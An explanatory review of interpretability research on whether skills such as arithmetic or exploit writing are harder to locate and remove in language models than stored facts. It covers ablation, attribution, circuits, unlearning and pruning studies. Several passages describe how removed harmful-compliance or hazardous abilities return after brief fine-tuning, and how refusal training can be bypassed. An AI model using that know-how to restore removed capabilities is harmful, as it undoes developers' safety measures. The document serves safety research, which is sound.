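# Whether skills are harder to locate in a language model than stored facts

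## What it means to locate a fact or a skill in a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. During training it learns many facts and skills, so one model can name the country whose capital is Paris, add two numbers and write a computer program. Localization is the attempt to show that one such fact or skill depends on a small, identifiable set of the network's parts. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations inside a network produce its output.

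Much of the practical interest comes from safety. For example, a developer might want a model that writes good software but can't write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in someone else's software to break in. Training the model to refuse requests for exploits leaves the skill in place for anyone who gets around the refusal. Removing the skill would be better, if it were located in a part of the model that could be cut out without damaging other skills.

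Many researchers have supposed that a single fact is stored in one place in the network, partly because an editing method called ROME can change one fact by rewriting one part of the network. Researchers disagree about skills. Some think skills consist of general operations that many tasks share, so nobody can separate them cleanly. Others think a skill leaves larger and more regular traces than any one fact, which should make it easier to find. Some researchers reply to both camps that facts are not stored in one place either.

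### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and from the last one the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds something to it. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the rule is

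$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the layer's attention heads add and $f_i^l$ is what its MLP block adds.

An attention head moves information from one token to another. In "Paris is the capital of", a head can carry information about Paris to the position of "of", where the model produces the next word. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed pattern to the residual stream in proportion to that number. Training sets the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how every head and neuron responds.

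Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes there stays unless a later layer cancels it. An attention head in layer 3 can therefore directly affect an MLP block in layer 30, and a behavior may depend on parts that are far apart. In this literature, a behavior is "local" if it depends on a few identifiable parts, even if they aren't adjacent.

A component is any part of a model that a researcher can switch off separately. The choice of component size matters because a skill might look compact at one scale and scattered at another. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) worked with models of two to four billion weights. Those models have between 234 and 1,188 components if the components are heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if they are single neurons.

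### Facts and skills

A fact association is one stored link between a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris", "capital of" and "France". A skill, or capability, is the ability to carry out a kind of task on inputs the model has never seen before. Addition is a skill because there are about 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and a model that adds them reliably cannot have memorized them all. A researcher can check a fact with a few rewordings of one sentence that all have the same answer, but checking a skill takes many problems with different answers, and these should not have been used in the search for the skill's components.

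Philosophers and psychologists made a similar distinction long before language models existed. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different in kind from knowing that something is the case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, part of his argument was that people can learn a truth all at once but learn a procedure gradually. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire took up the distinction in their 1980 study of amnesic patients. The best-known patient in research on amnesia, H.M., could form no new memories of facts or events after surgeons removed his hippocampus and surrounding tissue, but over ten trials he got better at tracing a star while looking only at its reflection in a mirror.

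Whether H.M.'s case shows a skill surviving without facts is contested. He could do the task only after hearing, at the start of each trial, what it involved. Stanley and Krakauer (2013), in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, argue that skilled action needs both trained precision of movement, which may not involve facts, and knowledge of what to do. The case is only an analogy for transformers, because they are not designed with a separate memory for facts and a single training process shapes all their weights.

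Even one short answer may mix recall with procedure. To add 17 and 25, a schoolchild remembers that 7 + 5 is 12, writes down the 2, carries the 1 and gets 42. The remembered sum is very like a fact association, while carrying is a procedure that works for any pair of numbers. Language models also seem to mix the two, but differently. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum while a parallel path works out its last digit. For 17 + 25, the same arrangement would yield "around 40" and "ends in 2", which together give 42. The last digit comes from something close to a memorized table of one-digit sums. If a developer deleted that table, the model would get worse at addition, and it would be hard to say whether it had lost a skill or a few dozen facts.

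(When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described carrying the 1. Its own account is therefore a poor guide to where its arithmetic happens.)

### Ablation and attribution

The most direct way to learn what a component does is to switch it off and see what breaks. This is ablation, and usually it means setting the component's output to zero. For a set of components $S$ and a task $T$, the measure is

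$$\text{drop}_T(S) = \text{accuracy on } T \text{ before} - \text{accuracy on } T \text{ after switching off } S$$

If a model gets 90% of sums right, but only 30% when a certain head's output is set to zero, the drop is 60 points. Some of that drop may have nothing to do with the head's job, because the rest of the network may never receive a zero there in normal use, and the unfamiliar input could itself cause errors. Researchers can substitute the head's average output instead. Li and Subramani ran their experiments both ways and reached the same conclusions.

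A more stubborn problem is cost. Ablating each of 350,000 neurons in turn, on a thousand examples, takes 350 million runs of the model. Attribution gets round this by estimating each component's contribution from gradients, the slopes that tell how much an output would change if some number inside the network changed slightly. A common version for neurons is integrated gradients. Let $\bar{w}$ be a neuron's normal activation on a prompt, and let $P(w)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the activation is $w$. The neuron's score is

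$$\text{Attr} = \bar{w} \int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar{w})\, d\alpha$$

The method raises the neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in small steps, measures how steeply the probability changes at each step, averages those slopes, and multiplies the average by the normal activation.

Calculating the slope at every step takes more work than calculating it once at the neuron's normal value, but it is useful because the response may have flattened out by then. Imagine a neuron with a normal activation of 4. As the activation rises from 0 to 2, the probability of the right answer climbs from 0.1 to 0.9, then stays there. The slope at 4 is zero, so a researcher who looked only there would conclude that the neuron does nothing. The average slope from 0 to 4 is 0.2, and multiplying it by 4 gives 0.8, which is how much the probability would fall if the neuron were set to 0.

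For a single neuron, the integral always equals the effect of ablation on that probability, so using it saves no computation. Turning up many neurons together does save computation, because one backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all of them. The scores then add up to the joint effect of the whole group, but a single neuron's score may differ from the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

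Attribution scores are estimates that vary by method. Li and Subramani used a variant of integrated gradients that averages slopes along a line between the original prompt and an altered prompt with a different answer. They also used relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with another signal passed backward through the layers. On the same examples, the two methods' rankings of components had a mean correlation of only 0.36. A high score is a reason to ablate the component, and the evidence comes from the ablation.

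The same idea works for single weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, wanted to find the weights that let a model comply with harmful requests. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss, a number that is high when the model finds a given response improbable:

$$I(W) = W \cdot \nabla_W \mathcal{L}$$

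If a weight's score on harmful responses is negative, setting the weight to zero should make those responses less likely. The researchers then scored all the weights again, this time on harmless tasks, and removed only those that mattered for the harmful responses but did not rank high for the harmless tasks.

### Four tests of a localization claim

A circuit is the set of components responsible for a behavior, together with the connections between them. Researchers can apply four tests to a candidate circuit.

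The most familiar test is necessity. Switching off, or ablating, the circuit should hurt performance on the task more than ablating any other part of the network of the same size. Li and Subramani therefore ablate a random set of components, matched in number and type, as a control. They subtract the accuracy after ablating the circuit from the accuracy after ablating the control, then divide the difference by the intact model's accuracy.

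A circuit is sufficient for a behavior if it reproduces the behavior with everything else off, which is a much harder test to pass than necessity. Orgad and colleagues removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model of eight billion, and harmful compliance fell sharply. But when they kept only those weights and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed. Orgad and colleagues say plainly that the weights are necessary for harmful compliance and are not the whole mechanism. A harmful answer also requires grammar, vocabulary and everything else that any answer requires. This may not matter much to a developer, who can disable the behavior by removing one necessary part, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to say that the skill is located in those weights.

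Consistency is the degree to which the same components matter across examples of a task. Li and Subramani find the highest-scoring components for each example separately and define the task's circuit as those that appear in at least some set share of the examples, such as half. They then measure what share of each example's components the circuit includes. If ten components matter for 17 + 25 and eight of them also matter for most other sums, the figure for that example is 80%. If consistency is low, the model may use a different set of components for each sum rather than a single addition circuit. For a single fact, the examples are rewordings of one statement, so consistency measures only whether the same components matter across those rewordings.

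The remaining criterion is specificity, the degree to which ablating a task's components harms that task more than others. It is easy to overlook because a component can score very high on the necessity test and still have no special connection with the task. The invented figures below illustrate this with a model's accuracy on two tasks when one component is switched off at a time.

| Component switched off | Addition | Capital cities |
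|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| Early MLP block | 10% | 12% |
| Head B | 40% | 88% |
| Head C | 89% | 35% |

Removing the early MLP block lowers accuracy on addition by 80 points, more than removing any other component in the table. It also lowers accuracy on capital cities by 78 points, so the block may do some early processing that every task relies on. A researcher who tested only addition might conclude that arithmetic is located there.

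Li and Subramani measure specificity as the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit minus the average damage to that task from ablating other tasks' circuits. If each circuit consists of only the one component whose ablation does the most damage, both tasks have the early MLP block as their circuit, and the difference is 80 minus 80, or zero.

Head B would interest the developer more. Turning it off lowers accuracy by 50 points on addition but only 2 on capital cities, so the target skill needs it and other tasks seldom use it. However, it is also the less necessary of addition's two important components. The model still gets 40% of its sums right without head B, and if the skill were writing exploits, a 40% success rate might be far too high.

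### Harder to find, to separate or to remove for good

The claim that skills are "harder to localize" than facts could mean any of three things, and evidence for one does not show whether the others are true.

Saying that skills are harder to locate than stored facts could mean that they are harder to find, so that a search is less likely to identify a small set of components that the skill depends on and that recur across new examples. It could also mean that skills are harder to separate, so that removing one does more damage to what the developer wants to keep. The early MLP block, for example, is easy to find but practically impossible to separate. Orgad and colleagues judge separability by removing more and more weights and plotting the decline in the unwanted ability against the decline in general performance. A separable ability falls steeply at first with little effect on general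 performance, whereas an entangled one falls only in proportion to the general decline.

The remaining possibility is that skills are harder to remove for good. Unlearning usually means changing a trained model so that it no longer has some chosen knowledge or skill, and relearning is the return of what was removed after a little further training. Removing the few weights that Orgad and colleagues identified did only limited damage to general performance, but the ability largely came back when they trained the altered model on a few harmful requests and answers. A developer who publishes a model's weights has to expect that somebody will try this.

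Many tests of unlearning use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark that measures hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing about the subject should score about 25%. Unlearning usually aims to bring the score down to that level while leaving scores on general tests unchanged. But picking the right option mostly takes knowledge, often of a single fact, so a model could in principle drop to 25% on the cybersecurity questions and still have the skill to write a working exploit.

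## The case that skills are harder to separate because they share parts

Writing an exploit takes many abilities that ordinary programming also takes, such as reading code, following what a program does with its data and writing code that runs. A developer who removed those abilities would ruin the model as a programmer. The argument that skills are harder to separate than facts generalizes from cases like this one. It treats a skill as something built from primitives, which are simple general operations such as copying a token or fetching a number from the text, and it has four premises:

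1. A skill is a composition of primitives.
2. The same primitives serve many other tasks.
3. Removing a primitive harms every task that uses it.
4. A fact association has no such dependants. A model that forgets the capital of France can still do nearly everything else.

If all four are true, deleting a fact is cheap, while deleting a skill costs the model other skills. The conclusion concerns separability only.

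Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) make the same contrast in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They argue that knowledge, such as a specific fact, is typically localized, whereas capabilities arise when many pieces of knowledge interact, which makes them "inherently more distributed throughout a model's parameters". They also worry that a model that had lost its knowledge of exploits might work them out again from basic programming concepts. Their paper is a review that bases its argument on what capabilities are, and it includes no experiment comparing capabilities with knowledge.

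(Dual use, which *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) discusses, is a different problem. One ability can serve good and bad ends, and that would be true even of a skill with a part of the network all to itself.)

### Skills as combinations

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical version of the idea that complex skills are combinations of simpler ones. Arora and Goyal suppose that each piece of text comes from a random draw of $k$ skills, and that a reader needs all $k$ to understand it. Their example is a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader has to resolve the pronoun "they", understand "because" and know something about councilmen and demonstrations.

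A model's competence at a skill is the share of comprehension questions it answers correctly on texts that require that skill. Its competence at a group of skills is the same share for texts that require all of them. With 10,000 basic skills, there are more than 400 trillion groups of four, far too many for a training set to include an example of each. A model that is competent at even a tenth of those groups must have learned to combine skills that never appeared together in its training data.

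Arora and Goyal assume the scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls as models and their training data get bigger. Under these laws, tenfold growth roughly halves the avoidable part of the error. Arora and Goyal also prove that after one halving, the level of competence their method guarantees for single skills extends to pairs of skills, and after another it extends to groups of four.

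This supports the first two premises, since a model that can combine skills in new ways presumably has them in some reusable form. However, Arora and Goyal describe texts and test scores, and they started from the scaling laws to avoid having to explain what happens inside the network. Their theorems would hold whether each skill had its own weights or all skills were spread over the same ones. Their list of skills also includes world knowledge, such as knowing what a permit is, so the theory doesn't distinguish facts from skills, and we can't use it to work out which are easier to remove.

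### Composite skills in small networks

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, examined the internals of networks instead. They wanted to make small models that do one thing well, so they tried to keep one skill and delete the rest, which is the reverse of the safety problem. Most of their evidence comes from small networks that are not language models, trained on an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity.

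The task is simple to do by hand. Take the string 111 101 100 011. The first three digits are control bits, and each switches on one subtask. The other nine are task bits, and each subtask uses three of them. The answer is the parity of the task bits that count, meaning 1 if they include an odd number of ones and 0 if they include an even number. With the same nine task bits, different control bits give different problems:

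| Control bits | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 101 | 2 | 0 |
| 010 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 001 | 011 | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 101 100 | 3 | 1 |
| 111 | 101 100 011 | 5 | 1 |

The first three rows are atomic problems, each with one subtask switched on, and the last two are composite. The answer to a composite problem is the parity of the atomic answers. In the last row, the atomic answers are 0, 1 and 0, which contain an odd number of 1s, so the composite answer is 1. A network can therefore solve a composite problem by solving the atomic ones and combining the results, which makes the atomic subtasks a good model of primitives.

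In their learning experiment, Michaud and colleagues used 64 task bits and four subtasks of four bits each, so the composite task was the parity of 16 bits. They trained 40 networks on a mixture of the atomic subtasks and the composite, and 27 learned the composite within two billion samples. None of the 40 networks they trained on the composite alone learned it.

Practice on the parts probably helps so much because each part is far easier to find than the whole. A network that sees only composite problems has to discover which 16 of the 64 bits matter, out of about 490 trillion possible sets. Finding 15 of the 16 doesn't help, because the missing bit changes the answer half the time. An atomic subtask involves only four bits, so there are about 635,000 possible sets. Once a network has all four atomic answers, it only needs to combine four values.

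That explanation is probably incomplete. According to it, the network computes the atomic answers in one layer and combines them in the next, but 19 of 40 networks with only one hidden layer also learned the composite from the mixture, although more slowly. The experiment also covers only how networks acquire a skill, not whether anyone can take it out again. Michaud and colleagues tested that by pruning, or permanently deleting neurons.

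They used two "skill trees" for this, each made up of three atomic subtasks and their composite. The trees shared no subtasks or task bits. After training a network on both trees, they ablated each neuron, recorded how much the loss on the first tree's composite changed, and deleted neurons starting with those that changed it least. Accuracy dropped quickly, so they trained the pruned network on that composite for another 1,000 steps. That is too few steps to learn the composite from scratch, so a recovery in accuracy means that some of the original mechanism survived the pruning.

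The trees were often entangled. Even after pruning a network as heavily as they could while preserving the first composite, Michaud and colleagues could still recover some of its performance on the second. But the amount of entanglement depended heavily on the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights. In some networks, the same procedure robustly removed the ability to perform the second composite.

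Some neurons mattered to subtasks in both trees, even though neither composite needed any of the other's subtasks, so shared primitives don't obviously explain the entanglement. The trees may still have had some machinery in common, since every subtask involves taking a parity. Michaud and colleagues offer the more general explanation that nothing in ordinary training encourages a network to keep its circuits in separate neurons. If that is right, the entanglement is partly an accident of training, and it could affect stored facts as much as skills.

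It is also something that more training can reduce. Michaud and colleagues continued training on the first composite while adding a penalty called group lasso to the loss $L$:

$$L + \lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}$$

Here $g$ is the group of weights belonging to one neuron, $\theta_i$ is a single weight and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each neuron adds the length of its weight vector to the total. Suppose one neuron has length 3 and another has length 1. Shortening either by 1 reduces the total by the same amount, so the penalty favors shrinking the small neuron all the way to zero if the network can do the task without it. If the penalty used squared lengths, shortening the large neuron by 1 would reduce the total by 5 and eliminating the small one would reduce it by only 1, so the network would tend to keep many small neurons.

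After 10,000 steps of this training, the researchers could prune the network much more heavily, and they couldn't bring the second composite back at any level of pruning. But the method weakens whatever the chosen task doesn't need, so a safety developer who wanted to remove one skill and keep thousands of others would have to include all the others in the additional training.

### Pruning a language model for Python

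Michaud and colleagues then pruned a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, aiming to preserve its performance on Python code. They deleted the MLP neurons and residual stream dimensions with the lowest attribution scores for Python. For comparison, they deleted the same amount at random.

Random deletion did more damage at first than deletion guided by attribution, but the gap closed as both models were retrained on Python. In one comparison, both models lost half their neurons and a fifth of their residual dimensions. The model pruned by attribution took 5,365 steps to return to the original loss of about 1.3, and by then the randomly pruned model was at 1.301. The result suggests that Llama does not have a separate set of neurons for Python, or at least not one that attribution can identify.

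This is weak evidence that no such set exists, because attribution was unreliable for some of the deleted parts. Its scores correlated well with the measured effects of ablation for neurons (0.80) but hardly at all for residual dimensions (0.05), so choosing residual dimensions by attribution was close to choosing at random. More than 5,000 steps of retraining can also rebuild much of what was deleted, so equal performance afterward doesn't mean that both deletions removed equally useful parts.

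Michaud and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They call the parity task "fairly contrived", and they can't rule out that a more sophisticated pruning method would separate skills better. They measured the language model's performance only on Python and didn't check which other skills the pruned models had lost. They also leave open whether a model's generality comes from a large collection of task-specific circuits or from a single unified algorithm. In the first case, extracting the right circuits should be possible in principle. In the second, it may be hard to make a narrow model as strong as a general one.

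### Whether sharing causes the damage

In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) ran what they describe as the first controlled test of whether removing something from a network does more harm when other things share its structure. They trained six small language models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. In every layer they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.

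Special training steps used biology articles to update only the reserved components, and ran the model on a sample of other articles with those components switched off. Across six models, the share of these steps ranged from none to all. The larger a model's share, the less its internal representations of biology overlapped with those of other subjects.

Wybitul and colleagues then used three unlearning methods to remove biology from each model, and compared how much this damaged other subjects when the models had forgotten the same amount of biology. With two of the methods, the damage in the most separated models was about a quarter of that in the ordinary model. With the third, it was only about 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped.

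This is good evidence for the premise about damage, although Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than the overlap. They also removed a body of knowledge, and a skill might behave differently. The more useful lesson for developers may be that they can partly choose how much sharing there is. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) used the same training method for removal itself. Restoring what had been removed took seven times as many steps of further training as after RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations on unwanted text.

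### Facts have dependants too

The premise that nothing depends on a single fact is harder to defend. Suppose a developer deletes the fact that whales breathe air, but the model still stores the facts that whales are mammals and that mammals breathe air. If the model can reason, it will infer the deleted fact from the other two. To prevent this, the developer has to delete one of those two facts, which support many other conclusions, or damage the model's ability to reason.

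Recalling a fact also uses general machinery. One way to make a model less likely to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris" is to make it forget what a capital is. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, compared weight changes and found that unlearning the Paris fact also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly.

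The premise works best for facts unconnected to anything else. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Fabien Roger (2024) describes how he and Aghyad Deeb tried to remove several kinds of fact. According to Roger's later correction, removal apparently succeeded for made-up pairs of names and birthdays but failed for facts that the models had learned in their main training. The birthdays were unconnected to other facts, but Deeb and Roger had also added them through further training, and Roger suspects that both differences matter.

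Recalling a fact, like exercising a skill, seems to use some parts that other tasks share and some that they don't. The composition argument therefore holds only if skills have few or no parts of their own, which is a stronger claim than that they use shared parts.

### One unshared part is enough

An unshared part is a component or connection that the target skill needs and other tasks seldom use. Imagine that writing exploits takes five parts, four of which also serve ordinary programming. These invented figures give a model's success rate on three tasks when a developer switches off one part at a time:

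| Part switched off | Writing exploits | Writing software | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Reading code | 2% | 15% | 90% |
| Following a program's data | 5% | 35% | 88% |
| Calculating | 20% | 60% | 5% |
| Writing code that runs | 0% | 5% | 90% |
| Recognizing which bugs let an outsider take control | 5% | 88% | 90% |

Exploit writing shares four of its five parts with writing software, and switching off any of those four lowers the score on writing software by at least 30 points. A developer can still disable exploit writing with little damage by switching off the fifth part, which cuts exploit writing from 80% to 5% and lowers the score on writing software by two points.

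The reason is that a skill fails if any necessary part fails. Let $D(p)$ be the damage to other tasks from removing part $p$. If the skill needs every one of its parts, then

$$\text{cost of disabling the skill} = \min_{p} D(p)$$

How hard it is to disable a skill without harming others depends only on the part whose removal would do the least damage to other skills. Additional parts can only reduce that minimum damage or leave it unchanged. In that respect, a complicated skill could be easier to disable than a simple one, because it has more parts that could be removed.

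The formula fails if the model has another way of doing a part's job. A developer would then have to remove both routes, and might not know about the second. The formula also doesn't show whether even the least harmful removal is acceptable. Security engineers need to recognize dangerous bugs in order to fix them, so a fuller table might have a column in which removing the last part did serious harm.

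Even a skill with no component of its own may have distinctive connections. 100 components form 4,950 possible pairs, so two tasks could use the same components but connect them differently. Cutting a connection is harder than ablating a component because all components share the residual stream instead of being linked by separate wires. The developer would have to alter a later component so that it stopped responding to one earlier component's output but still responded normally to everything else.

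Roger reaches a similar conclusion by considering the information that skills require. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing recursive functions (functions that call themselves) requires knowing certain patterns. Roger thinks a developer could make a model unlearn this information much as it would unlearn facts, and that most skills depend on information of this kind. For hacking, the information might be the known classes of software vulnerability.

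Roger acknowledges that removing information won't stop a model from using permitted knowledge for a forbidden purpose, rediscovering what was removed, or reading it in a prompt. His experiments with Deeb don't test the idea for skills, because he and Deeb deliberately dropped skill-based questions from their version of WMDP.

One way to test whether real skills have an unshared part is to search for attention heads that serve mathematics. Orgad and colleagues provide an encouraging case. Harmful compliance shares much of what it needs with other tasks, but it still depended on the few weights they removed.

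### Why the skill may come back

Removing only the unshared part of the imagined skill leaves the other four parts intact, so an attacker has to rebuild one part instead of five to restore the skill. The parity networks give some idea of how much this could help. Most of the networks that also practiced the parts learned the composite, and none of the others did. But they learned the parts and the composite together, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) offers another explanation for easy relearning, which is that unlearning adds a single inhibiting mechanism that a little more training removes.

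A developer might respond by damaging the shared parts as well, so that more of the skill would need rebuilding. Work on unlearning facts suggests that the added forgetting might not last. Sondej and Yang made the same attempt at relearning after each of 50 unlearning runs. Forgetting lasted if it occurred before the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, but forgetting after that point was usually reversible. They think an attacker can easily repair general representations through retraining, because almost any text in the same field uses them.

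Their method therefore leaves general representations alone. It finds the directions in a model's activations and gradients that are common to many texts, subtracts them, and changes the weights using only what remains. On hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts in an eight-billion-weight Llama model, it reduced post-relearning accuracy over 30 times as much as the best competing method did, with a thirtieth of the disruption to general performance. For facts, then, targeting only the unshared part appears to do less damage and last longer.

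The same may not be true of skills. The attackers in Sondej and Yang's experiment trained on different facts from the ones they hoped to recover, and one fact seldom reveals another. Examples of a skill are more informative because they use the same procedure. A model that had lost only the procedure for carrying in addition, for example, could relearn it from a few solved problems and then use it on numbers that the attacker never supplied.

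## The case that skills are easier to find than single facts

A skill uses a shared procedure across many inputs, which might help an attacker restore the skill but could also help a researcher find it. A researcher studying addition can give the model thousands of different problems, and the same components should be involved each time. For a fact such as the capital of France, there are only a few ways to reword one sentence.

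### Averaging over many examples

A neuron's attribution score on a single prompt is a noisy measurement. Suppose it is the neuron's real contribution to the task plus an error that depends on the particular words and numbers in the prompt. If the errors on different prompts are independent and have a typical size of $\sigma$, averaging over $n$ prompts leaves the contribution as it was and shrinks the error to

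$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Five paraphrases of a fact shrink the error about 2.2-fold. Using the roughly 8,000 grade-school math word problems in GSM8K would shrink it about 89-fold.

This matters because a model has so many neurons. If errors follow a bell curve, the highest scorer among 350,000 neurons that contribute nothing will have an average score of about 4.6 times the remaining error by chance alone. A neuron that does contribute has to exceed that to stand out, which takes a contribution of about twice $\sigma$ with five paraphrases but only a twentieth of $\sigma$ with 8,000 problems.

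Real prompts aren't independent, though. If the errors on any two prompts have a correlation of $\rho$, the error that remains after averaging is

$$\sigma \sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If the errors on different prompts have a correlation of 0.2, averaging over five prompts leaves an error of 0.6$\sigma$ and averaging over 8,000 leaves 0.45$\sigma$, so most of the advantage of using more prompts disappears. Errors are probably more strongly correlated across paraphrases of one fact than across math problems, since the paraphrases all contain the same name. But GSM8K problems share a format, and averaging over more of them won't distinguish a neuron that does math from one that responds to short stories ending in a question.

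The argument also assumes that a neuron contributes about equally to every example. If the neuron matters for only one addition problem in fifty, its average contribution is a fiftieth as large, and the extra examples may only offset that reduction.

Even where these assumptions hold, the argument applies only to finding a skill, not to separating it from the model's other abilities. Testing on more math problems gives a better estimate of how much a component matters for math, but doesn't measure how much it matters for anything else. In the invented table of addition and capital cities, the early MLP block would get a high, precise score for addition, but removing it would also ruin the model's recall of capitals.

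### Neurons that recur across a dataset

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, argue that capabilities have a location in a language model but individual facts don't. To test the claim about facts, they took 1,000 from an existing dataset, had GPT-4o reword each one four times, and applied three locating methods to all five versions in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. A method that finds where a fact is stored should point to the same place however the fact is worded.

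The paper gives two sets of results for this test:

| Method | What it locates | Overlap between wordings, in the introduction | Overlap between wordings, in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons | About 15 neurons per fact | 27.5% | 37.3% |
| Causal tracing, from the ROME paper | The three most important layers | 37.3% | 32.7% |
| Knowledge circuits | A chain of connected components | 32.7% | 7.2% |

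The figures in the body also appear in the paper's summary table, so the introduction is probably wrong. Using either set of figures doesn't change the main finding, because every figure is below 40%.

An overlap of 37.3% may not be low. GPT-J has roughly 460,000 MLP neurons, and two random sets of 15 would almost never have one in common, yet two wordings of a fact shared between five and six. Chance alone would give an overlap of about 11% for layers, since the method always picks three out of 28. The 7.2% for circuits may reflect a stricter standard, because Huang and colleagues seem to have asked whether the whole chain was the same. The located parts therefore depend on the fact, but also a good deal on the wording. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) likewise suggest in *Knowledge Localization* that the usual picture of a fact stored in a few fixed neurons may be too rigid.

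Huang and colleagues also compared the located neurons with random ones. Doubling the activations of the located neurons made the right answer more probable for 85.1% of facts, while doubling those of random neurons did so for 72.3%. Setting the located neurons to zero made the right answer less probable for 72.4% of facts, but setting random neurons to zero did so more often, for 82.6%. However, these percentages measure only how often the probability moved in a given direction, not how far, and random neurons might change it by a trivial amount.

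To find a skill, they calculated each neuron's integrated-gradients score for every token of the correct answer to a problem, then averaged the scores over the tokens and over all the problems in a dataset. They kept neuron $j$ if its score was far from the average for all neurons:

$$|\text{Score}_j - \text{mean}(\text{Score})| > 6 \cdot \text{var}(\text{Score})$$

The paper defines "var" as the variance but probably means the standard deviation. With the variance, the choice of neurons would depend on the units. For example, writing probabilities as percentages instead of fractions would multiply the left side by 100 and the right side by 10,000.

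In Llama-2-7B, this threshold selected 0.14% of the neurons for GSM8K, or about 490. Huang and colleagues then split their 1,600 GSM8K problems into two parts and ran the search on each part separately. The two resulting sets of neurons overlapped by 96.42%. Across three models and five datasets covering math, programming and sentiment, the overlaps ranged from 83.62% to 98.32%.

It would be wrong to set 96% for a skill against 37% for a fact, because the first figure compares averages over hundreds of prompts and the second compares single prompts. Averages agree with each other much better than the measurements that go into them. If scores on two single prompts have a correlation of $r$, then averages over two separate sets of $n$ prompts have a correlation of

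$$\frac{nr}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

Psychologists know this as the Spearman–Brown formula and use it to work out how much longer a test must be to give reliable marks. If the scores for any two math problems correlate at only 0.05, two averages, each over 800 problems, will still correlate at 0.98. A model could therefore use largely different neurons for each problem and still produce a result like the one for GSM8K. In the paper's own plots, the overlap rises with the number of examples, as the formula predicts.

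A fairer test would compare single prompts that exercise the same skill. Huang and colleagues came close with 1,000 pairs of prompts, such as "provides the correct answer for 1+1=?" and "programs Python code for 1+1=?". The prompts in a pair contain the same sum but call for different skills, and the neurons located for them coincided at a rate of 15.6%. The rate was 7.3% among all prompts that asked for an answer and 8.6% among all that asked for code. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that examples of one skill share something inside the model.

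According to their formula, though, these rates aren't comparable. The 15.6% is an average over pairs of sets, so it counts any neuron that appears in both sets of a pair, while the 7.3% and 8.6% count only neurons that appear in all 1,000 sets. If every neuron located for one sum had a 99% chance of turning up for each other sum, any two sets would overlap by 99%, but fewer than one neuron in 20,000 would appear in all of them.

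In that light, 7.3% looks impressive. Two prompts that call for the same skill must overlap by at least that much, and probably by far more. But without the figure for pairs, nobody can tell whether sharing a skill matters more than sharing a sum. The denominator of these percentages is also unclear. The formula divides by the number of neurons in the whole model, which, taken literally, would mean that more than 30,000 neurons were important for every prompt.

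### Whether those neurons belong to one skill

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons they found with one dataset matter for others. The neurons found with GSM8K overlapped 92% with those found with MetaMath, another math dataset, but only 15% with those found with Code25K, a dataset of programs. The located neurons evidently reflect the kind of task to some extent.

The ablation results are less encouraging. This table gives the change in Llama-2-7B's accuracy, in percentage points, when Huang and colleagues set each dataset's neurons to zero. Emotion tests recognizing the emotion in a text, and IMDb tests judging film reviews.

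| Neurons set to zero | Emotion | IMDb | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those found with GSM8K | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Those found with Emotion | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
| Those found with Code25K | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |

The located neurons clearly matter, because ablating the same number of random neurons lowered the Emotion score by only 0.13 points. But the math neurons mattered at least as much for recognizing emotions as the emotion neurons did. By Li and Subramani's measure of specificity, Emotion scores −2 points and Code25K about 3.

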